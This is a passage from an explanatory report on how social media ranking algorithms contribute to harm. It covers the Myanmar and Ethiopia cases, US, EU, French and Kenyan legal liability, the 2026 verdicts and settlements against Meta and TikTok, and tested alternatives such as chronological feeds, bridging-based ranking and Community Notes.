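By 2017 the harm was foreseeable. Activists had raised hate speech in Myanmar with Facebook since 2012. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on the platform and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. The company then had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country. There is no public proof that senior managers knew the algorithm was boosting anti-Rohingya posts and chose to leave it that way, so the best-supported charge is that Facebook failed to investigate despite repeated warnings. The UN mission's detailed findings, reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, recommend that platforms assess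 the human rights impact of their products before entering any new market, especially one with ethnic tensions.

Meta can have a duty to repair harm before anyone calculates Facebook's exact share of the blame. Rohingya groups asked Meta for $1 million to fund education in the refugee camps, about $1.40 for each person who fled in 2017. Amnesty International reports that Meta refused.

Facebook still leaves some hateful posts up in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* tracked 232 hateful posts. Facebook removed 57% of them before anyone on the team reported them, but reporting the others achieved almost nothing, according to DVB. The study tested moderation, so it doesn't show whether the feed still gives such posts extra reach.

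### The case for the operators

Operators can say that users choose whom to follow and what to click on, and that people hated the Rohingya long before Facebook. One person told BSR that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." This is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook alone. But a user's choice can excuse only harm to that user, and the Rohingya did not consent to what their neighbours read. In an internal memo from March 2020, a Facebook employee thought that users share responsibility for posts from accounts they follow, but that the company is entirely responsible for harm from groups and pages it suggests without being asked.

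Operators can add that many measured effects are small or disputed. Careful researchers often disagree, so it is unreasonable to blame a company for not acting on every alarming study. However, even a small effect can matter when a platform has many users, and Facebook had about 20 million in Myanmar in 2018. Operators also hold the best evidence, so uncertainty is a poor excuse for inaction if they could have reduced it.

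The best argument in operators' defence is that every way of ordering posts has side effects. A chronological feed favours people who post constantly, and in the 2020 Facebook experiment it showed a larger share of untrustworthy material than the ranked feed. To establish that an operator did wrong, critics therefore need to show both a bad effect and that the operator had a better option or never looked for one.

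The Facebook memo accepted that harm is inherent in ranking but drew the opposite conclusion, that choosing an order "makes us responsible for any harm caused by exposure to that content". If that means blame for every harm, it goes too far, because any order would cause some harm. But the memo is right that the company can't treat keeping its current ranking as doing nothing. If Facebook had compared its ranking with a chronological feed in Myanmar in 2014 and found that both spread as much hatred, it would have a good defence of the algorithm. Because Meta would not discuss the years before 2017, outsiders can't tell whether it ever made that comparison.

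## What does the law hold companies liable for?

American law protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, but courts disagree about whether it also protects a platform's decision to recommend a post. Many plaintiffs have therefore sued over how companies designed their apps or described them to the public. European Union law instead requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce harmful effects of their recommenders, whether or not anyone intended those effects.

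### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, because Prodigy moderated its message boards and so acted as a publisher. CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate, had escaped liability in 1991. Together, the two rulings gave services a legal reason not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

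If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user, but Section 230 protects Meta from liability. That protection does not cover lies written by Meta's own staff.

Recommendations are harder to classify, because users make the content but the company's system chooses who sees it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas supporters together. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that deciding whom to show a post is part of publishing it. Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed, comparing Facebook to an acquaintance who has read everything by two authors and tells them they would get along. The acquaintance passes on information about other people but also makes a suggestion of his own.

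### The Supreme Court's terrorism cases

Many lawyers expected *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) to settle the question. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court considered the case alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which concerned a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people.

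Both families relied on a law that makes companies liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to terrorism. In *Taamneh*, the justices unanimously held that the platforms had not done this. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that their algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". The algorithms matched Islamic State videos with people likely to watch them, as they did with any other videos. The Court said that the Gonzalez family's claim seemed to fail for much the same reason, and declined to rule on Section 230.

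The platforms won *Taamneh* partly because nobody had programmed their algorithms to promote terrorism. However, the ruling interprets a law about knowingly assisting others, so it does not prevent other laws from making a company liable for harm it causes carelessly.

### Is ranking the company's own speech?

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to compile a feed, as a newspaper does when it selects articles. The First Amendment's protection of speech therefore covers those choices.

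Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother said TikTok had recommended a video of it on the For You feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Section 230 protects platforms only from claims over information provided by someone else, so it did not block the claims based on those recommendations.

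It helps platforms to argue that ranking is their own speech when they challenge a law that regulates feeds, but this conflicts with arguing that the speech belongs to the user, which helps them when someone sues over a recommendation.

Critics of *Anderson* see no contradiction between the two arguments. A newspaper that prints readers' letters expresses itself by choosing them, but still publishes other people's words, and Section 230 protects publishers. This objection is strong because if every editorial choice turned users' posts into the platform's own speech, a platform could lose its immunity by moderating, an outcome Congress wanted to prevent.

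Other appeals courts have mostly sided with the platforms. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. A federal appeals court held that sorting posts is publishing, so Section 230 applied. It also found that she had not adequately connected Facebook's conduct to the murder.

In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court considered similar claims about a racist shooting in Buffalo. It held, by three votes to two, that Section 230 protected the platforms and that the First Amendment would protect them if ranking were their own speech, so the claims failed either way.

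| How a court classifies ranking | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing other people's posts | Protects the company | Rarely needed |
| The company's own speech | Does not apply, according to *Anderson* | Gives some protection |
| An automatic response to users' behaviour | May still apply | Left open in *Moody* |

Even without Section 230, a publisher can be hard to hold liable. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ruling that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. But the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech; defamation, for example, is an exception.

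The last row of the table matters most for unintended behaviour. In a footnote in *Moody*, Kagan said that the Court was not considering feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users act online, without regard to separate content standards. If a company says that its model simply learns what people engage with, this supports the claim that it did not choose a harmful pattern but weakens the claim that the pattern expresses its views.

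Few real feeds fit the footnote exactly. On X, for example, people still set the weights and filters. In *Anderson*, the court noted the complaint's allegation that TikTok's algorithm used information such as age as well as users' online activity. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), another appeals court refused to block California's restrictions on "addictive feeds" for children as a whole, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. Judges will therefore need the kind of technical evidence that outsiders struggle to get.

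### Suing over design

A plaintiff can avoid some of these questions by suing over how a company designed its product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the claim concerned Snap's duty as a designer, not anything users had posted.

A young woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, made a similar argument in Los Angeles. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so a feed never ends.

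In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

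The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable under the state's consumer protection law for unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that jurors imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. The state had argued that Meta knew its services were less safe than it said. Section 230 is a weaker defence against such a claim, because Meta itself made the statements about safety.

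A judge then heard the second part of the New Mexico case without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Public nuisance claims traditionally cover problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the judge compared the effects on children to pollution spreading from a factory. Meta had argued that it had not interfered with any public right and that the state was ignoring other apps. Meta said it would appeal.

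The judge accepted that addictive algorithms had contributed to the nuisance, but did not order Meta to change them. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay. He did limit teenagers' hours and restrict notifications. Meta must pay for the harm but can keep the same ranking unless an appeal changes the ruling.

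*No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that New Mexico has since won a much larger judgment in a separate case. Jurors found that Meta had wilfully broken the same consumer law 43,899,720 times by misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. In October the judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

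### Knowledge and intent in the verdicts

A company can be negligent about a risk it never noticed, because jurors ask whether a reasonable company would have acted differently.

Under California law, jurors in Los Angeles could award punitive damages only if they also found clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "conscious disregard" for other people's safety, so jurors could find that Meta or YouTube acted with malice if the company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway, even if it did not intend to hurt anyone.

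The first New Mexico jury found that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). This finding does not establish that Meta aimed to cause the harm.

These verdicts give little guidance on liability for patterns that a model has learned. Infinite scroll, autoplay and a company's statements about safety are all deliberate. No jury in these cases had to decide whether a company was liable for a tendency in its ranking that nobody had specified.

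Claims about concealment may also give companies a reason not to study their own feeds, since plaintiffs can use internal research to prove what a company knew. Plaintiffs may still be able to prove negligence without that research.

### Settlements

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in California, Meta settled similar claims with 47 states without accepting liability. Boston 25 News' *Meta to pay up to $17.1 billion in settlement* (2026) reports that Meta will pay about $12 billion at first, and the full $17.1 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube also settle and accept comparable terms. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

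The judge had earlier ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from part of the states' case but let claims about misleading statements continue, according to insider.gr's *Η Meta αντιμέτωπη με αγωγές σχετικά με τον εθισμό των εφήβων*. At trial, the states confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, with his public statements promoting a "Take a Break" feature. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

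Meta agreed to set a default two-hour daily limit for under-18s, to offer young users a non-personalised feed, and to give an independent auditor broad access to company information. A separate order forbids misleading statements about Meta's safety features. States can enforce that order directly, without proving a new breach of consumer law.

A month later TikTok settled with Alabama, days before the first jury trial of a state's claims against it was due to start. Alabama had alleged that TikTok's algorithm pushed teenagers towards increasingly intense videos about violence and self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026). TikTok had argued that Section 230 protected it. It will pay at least $100 million, and up to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general reach similar agreements in time. Attack of the Fanboy's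 *What the TikTok Alabama settlement changes for teens* reports that TikTok admitted no wrongdoing.

Teenagers in Alabama will also be able to get a feed that is not based on their viewing history. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* describes this as an option, while Attack of the Fanboy says the attorney general's office lists it as the default. The difference could matter a great deal because very few TikTok users choose such a feed themselves.

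The allegation about increasingly intense videos concerned learned behaviour much more directly than the arguments in Los Angeles did. But because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether it was true, and much of the evidence may remain secret. TikTok has settled every case against it that courts have selected for trial.

### The European Union's duty to assess and reduce risks

European law also gives platforms some immunity. Under the DSA, a company that stores users' posts is not liable for illegal ones it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's highest court held that recommending videos based on users' preferences did not by itself mean that YouTube knew about particular illegal uploads.

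The DSA also imposes duties that do not depend on any particular post. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they identify. These measures may include changing the recommender.

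Under these articles, the European Commission can find a breach if the company's assessment was careless or its protections were inadequate. It does not have to prove that anyone intended an effect, that the effect made a particular person ill, or that the harmful videos were illegal.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so a fine based on that year could reach about $12 billion. Anyone who wants compensation has to claim it separately and prove their own loss.

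On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long children spent on the app at night. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and suggested effective breaks from the app and changes to the recommender. TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform categorically false and said it would challenge the findings.

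In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, too, had used addictive design. It had been investigating Facebook and Instagram since May 2024 over concerns that their systems, including their algorithms, might encourage addictive behaviour in children.

Neither set of findings establishes that the company broke the law, and nor do the Commission's November 2026 findings about repetitive, harmful videos on TikTok. The Commission fined X in a final decision, but the fine did not concern Articles 34 and 35. It is therefore still unclear how much a company must do to make a recommender safe enough, and a company can challenge a final decision in the EU's courts.

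### The French inquiry into X

French prosecutors are investigating whether someone deliberately distorted X's algorithm. They opened the inquiry in January 2025, after a member of parliament reported that biased algorithms had probably distorted the operation of an automated data processing system. *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (WTOP News, 2026) lists manipulation of such a system by an organised group among the suspected offences. The inquiry now also covers sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial by Grok.

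Police searched X's French offices in February 2026. Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend interviews in April. In May, prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*. Formal investigation requires substantial evidence but does not always lead to a trial. Musk has called the inquiry politically motivated.

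In late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for judges to place Musk under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

French criminal law generally requires intent, and legislators wrote this offence mainly with hacking in mind. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a company can unlawfully distort a system it owns, and that someone did so on purpose. Measurements showing that X favours the right would not be enough, because a ranking algorithm can learn that bias from user engagement without anyone intending it. An instruction to engineers to favour the right would be much better evidence of intent.

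### The Kenyan case over Ethiopia

In Kenya, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, are suing Meta over Facebook's role in the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts. One of the petitioners is Abrham Meareg, whose father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that a Facebook post three weeks earlier had begun a series of attacks on him for being Tigrayan.

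In a Kenyan court case against Meta over Ethiopian hate speech, the petitioners want Facebook to demote viral hate and employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, 2026). They also want two compensation funds totalling £1.8 billion (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *£2bn Meta court case over Ethiopian hate speech clears legal hurdle*, 2025).

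Most of the litigation so far has been about whether a Kenyan court can hear the case. Meta argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms send disputes to American courts. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025 because moderators working for Facebook had been based in Nairobi. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* quotes the judge referring to "acts or omissions" by those moderators. That reasoning fits a failure to remove posts better than amplification, since the moderators did not build the ranking system.

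Digital Policy Alert reports that at least three judges will hear the case. Gathimba wrote that on 12 November 2026 the court would consider Meta's objections to new evidence. Nobody has yet ruled on whether Facebook's algorithm contributed to the killing.

Kenya's bill of rights binds private companies as well as the state, and the High Court can decide whether someone has violated or threatened a right. The petitioners may therefore not need to prove that Meta intended harm. They will probably have more trouble proving that the ranking caused the harm, because anger at the professor could have spread through shares and comments even in a chronological feed. They need evidence of what the ranking added.

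### What each law requires

| Law | What the other side must prove | Intent or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-terrorism law | The company gave substantial help to terrorism | It helped knowingly |
| US negligence law | The company was careless, and this was a substantial cause of someone's harm | Only for punitive damages |
| New Mexico consumer law, for deception | The company misled people | It did so knowingly |
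| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The company did not properly assess or reduce a systemic risk | Not for a breach, but a fine requires intent or negligence |
| French law on data systems | Someone distorted how the system works | Intent |
| Kenya's bill of rights | The company violated or threatened a right | Not yet decided for recommenders |

Suppose a feed learns to show dieting videos to teenagers with eating disorders. Nobody at the company knows, but a routine test would have revealed it. A French prosecutor would have no case for deliberate distortion. An American family could claim negligence, but would have to overcome Section 230 and prove that the videos made their child worse. The European Commission would need to show only that the company should have found the risk and reduced it.

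If the company then discovers the pattern, leaves it in place and tells parents the feed is safe, an American state can sue over the false statement, and the family has a stronger case for punitive damages. The deception claim is much weaker if the company leaves the pattern in place but says nothing, even though the teenagers see the same videos.

If no reasonable test would have revealed the pattern, the company was probably not negligent in either place. But once someone discovers it, the effect is "actual" under Article 34, and the company has to take reasonable steps to reduce it, even though it was not to blame for the effect.

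## Can the ranking be changed without new side effects?

A company that has to reduce a harmful effect of its ranking needs a better way to rank posts. It could sort them by time, give users more control, rank by what people say they value, reward posts that people on opposing sides approve of, or let outsiders supply the ranking. Tests have found measurable benefits from several of these changes, but also new problems.

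### Chronological feeds

The simplest change is to switch to a chronological feed, which platforms often use to meet the DSA's requirement to offer a feed without profiling. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, the switch reduced the time people spent on the services and increased the share of untrustworthy material they saw. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, adds that spammers can exploit these feeds by posting constantly. Users often return to the ranked feed even though they complain about it.

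An experiment on individuals can't show what would happen if everybody switched. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated this using the retweets that active Italian Twitter users gave to politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. For each user and account, their Exposure-Engagement model calculates:

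expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of those posts that come from the account × chance of retweeting one

The first two factors describe exposure and the third describes engagement, so the researchers could change the recommender while keeping users' behaviour the same. They compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and with a ranking of their own, which gave less advantage to accounts that post a lot and relied less on what very similar users had retweeted.

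| Change from Twitter's ranking | Chronological feed | Researchers' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets per user per month | −1.5 | +3.8 |
| Diversity of accounts retweeted (maximum 1) | +0.012 | +0.001 |
| Segregation of audiences | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Each month's data covered 75 to 90 accounts, so the chronological feed's gain in diversity amounts to about one more account per user. Segregation, the extent to which audiences divide into separate groups, fell in every simulation when all users switched. The researchers' ranking increased retweets, but its other benefits were about a tenth as large.

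The model tracked real differences between months fairly well, with correlations of 0.86 for retweets, 0.85 for diversity and 0.61 for segregation. But its chronological feed shows posts only from accounts that the user retweeted the month before, so nobody discovers a new one. The model also holds fixed how much accounts post and how many posts users look at, even though use fell in the Facebook experiment. A simulation like this can help researchers compare designs under stated assumptions and choose which to try, but it can't establish that real people would behave as assumed.

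### Buttons and settings

Users could instead correct the ranking themselves. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 22,000 volunteers. When a volunteer rejected a video, a browser extension sent YouTube one type of feedback, or none in the control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because blocking them could create echo chambers.

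More recent tests by Ofcom, the British regulator, examined whether people use such tools. Only 26% of the users it surveyed had used content controls, according to the eSafety Commissioner. Making a "hide post" button easier to find led people to hide more posts but block and report less. That could leave other users worse off, because reporting a post may get it removed for everyone, not just the person who reports it. In another test, teenagers were less likely to use content controls after reading how the controls restrict content, perhaps because the explanation made them curious about what they were missing.

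Asking users whether a control works is not a reliable check. The 2022 review by Stray and colleagues cites research in which fake controls could make people more satisfied, and other research in which people did not notice large effects from real ones. Operators and auditors therefore need to measure how the control changes the feed. Stray and colleagues also ask whether a service should refuse when someone with an eating disorder requests more dieting videos.

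### Ranking by what people say they value

Few people answer surveys, so a platform that wants to rank by survey answers has to predict the answers of everyone else. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It trains a model on these ratings to predict how other viewers would respond.

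Such a prediction could change the order of the earlier invented feed, where the chances of engagement and of a "yes" to more such posts were 4% and 10% for a provoking post, and 3% and 80% for a good one. Suppose the platform adds the chance of a "yes", multiplied by a weight w, to the chance of engagement. Good posts then come first when

0.03 + 0.8w > 0.04 + 0.1w

which is true when w is above 1/70. A tiny weight is enough, but the posts at the top now get a quarter less engagement. A weaker model would need more help. If it had so little data that it predicted 45% for good posts and 35% for provoking ones, w would have to be above 1/10.

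The eSafety Commissioner reports that platforms rarely use tools like these to promote long-term value for users. These tools can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, most posts from the other political side disappeared.

Ranking by quality avoids relying on each user's taste, but someone then has to decide which sources are good. The eSafety Commissioner recommends authoritativeness as one possible measure, and says the choice of authoritative sources needs consultation, testing and public scrutiny.

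### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking rewards items that get approval from people who usually disagree. X uses it in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The system decides which notes to display but does not order the feed. Meta also uses a bridging algorithm for its notes, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how such notes work across languages.

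X's model predicts each rating as follows:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The model infers the positions from who has agreed with whom. It attributes any difference in a note's ratings between the two sides to the note's position, and treats the rest as the note's helpfulness. Under its basic rule, X displays a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

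In an invented example, 900 raters have a position of +1 and 100 have −1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and the average and leniency add up to 0.4.

| | Approval among the 900 | Approval among the 100 | Overall approval | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0 | 0.42 |

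Until February 2022 X used a majority rule, which required 84% approval. It would have displayed note A and not note B, while the new rule does the opposite. (The real model also pulls every value towards zero, particularly helpfulness, which makes the threshold harder to reach.)

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared contributors before and after the switch. Afterwards, contributors divided less cleanly into two camps, but the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Under the new rule, more notes also remained without a verdict. Other things changed at the same time, including the number of contributors, so the comparison does not prove that the algorithm caused any of these differences.

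The evidence is better on what a note does once it appears. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) compared each of 6,757 posts that received notes with a weighted average of posts that had followed a similar course but whose proposed notes never appeared.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
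|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because notes arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours. Earlier estimates conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions one study that found 61% less spread and a later one by the same team that found no effect on engagement.

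Requiring agreement also keeps most notes from appearing. Of the 437,396 notes studied in Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, only 10% were ever displayed, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note is displayed, it quickly gets many new ratings. People who usually agree with its author rate it up and those who usually disagree rate it down, which can destroy the consensus that got it displayed.

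The model can also miss some kinds of disagreement, because it places everyone on a single line that mostly reflects left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a second, largely separate division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those most neutral on the second division, but only 11.7% of the most divisive ones. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and they leave open whether X should publish them. But the result means that whoever designs a bridging system also decides which disagreements it can detect.

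### Bridging in ordinary feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested similar ideas on the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed what 9,386 American desktop users saw around the 2024 election, over a period of six months. The researchers randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five rankers:

- one that promoted posts with "bridging" qualities such as compassion and reasoning
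- one that did this and also demoted insults and outrage
- one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes
- one that showed political posts predicted to interest both Republicans and Democrats
- one that added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, close to the two points that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Only two rankers had a clear effect individually, the one that demoted outrage (−0.042) and the one that added news (−0.044). The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

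As a side effect, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the news ranker and the one that contradicted stereotypes. The ranker that demoted outrage reduced polarisation without a clear fall in reported experience, so it looks like the best candidate for a larger test.

These results need some caution. The researchers measured ten main outcomes, and if no ranker had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues makes luck a less likely explanation. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, and 62% of the full sample leaned Democratic.

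The new rankers also relied on proxies. The researchers dropped a measure of "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length, so ranking by it would have encouraged people to write longer comments rather than more nuanced ones. The researchers expect a full launch to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because creators would adapt to the new incentives. This is possible, but creators could also learn to fool the software.

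### Letting users choose someone else's ranker

Middleware is software from a third party that ranks posts on a platform it doesn't own. The platform would still store the posts and run the app, but users could choose a ranker made by a newspaper, a charity or another company. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already offers feeds built by outsiders. On other services, a browser extension can re-rank the feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension sent posts to the researchers' server and displayed the new order half a second later. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

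Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, and they can only work with the posts the platform sends. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, warns that access to all the posts a platform might show is increasingly limited. If a tool receives 50 angry posts and can only reorder them, it cannot make the feed calm. Platforms could provide more posts, but the company the user chose would then have access to posts by friends who never agreed to that.

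It is less clear who would be responsible for the results. If responsibility follows control, the platform would be responsible for the posts it supplies and the default ranker, and the third party for the order and for checking its effects. In practice, each could blame the other or the user. A ranker with a million users would be too small for the DSA's duties on very large platforms, while the platform could say it hadn't chosen the order. People might also pick a ranker that shows them only posts from their own side.

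### Why operators may not adopt what works

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankers reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking was not the best available even for keeping people on the site. These figures cover only desktop use and do not measure revenue, so an operator can't use them to estimate what a change would cost in revenue. An operator paid by advertisers would still notice any loss of time, and most of the benefit of calmer politics would go to society rather than to the operator.

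Operators' tests are also much better at detecting lost engagement than benefits such as lower polarisation. Kuaishou could measure a 0.021% change in how many users returned, using data it already collected. A simple comparison would need survey answers from about 21,500 people in each group to detect a change of 0.027 standard deviations in polarisation. A company that doesn't run such surveys will see only the lost minutes. Even if it sees the benefit, it may worry that users will move to a competitor that keeps the more engaging feed.

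Rules that apply to every large platform would reduce this worry. The eSafety Commissioner wants companies to test their recommenders continually and to optimise for measures such as authoritativeness or diversity instead of, or as well as, engagement. It also wants human reviewers to check material at risk of being amplified. Companies should tell users, regulators and researchers what their algorithms are meant to achieve, it says. It supports more user controls but says the burden of safety should never fall solely on users.

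These recommendations contain no numerical targets, and the position paper creates no new legal duties. But the Australian government has committed to legislating a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harms. The duty's effect on ranking will depend partly on whether platforms have to measure harms such as polarisation as carefully as they measure the time users spend.
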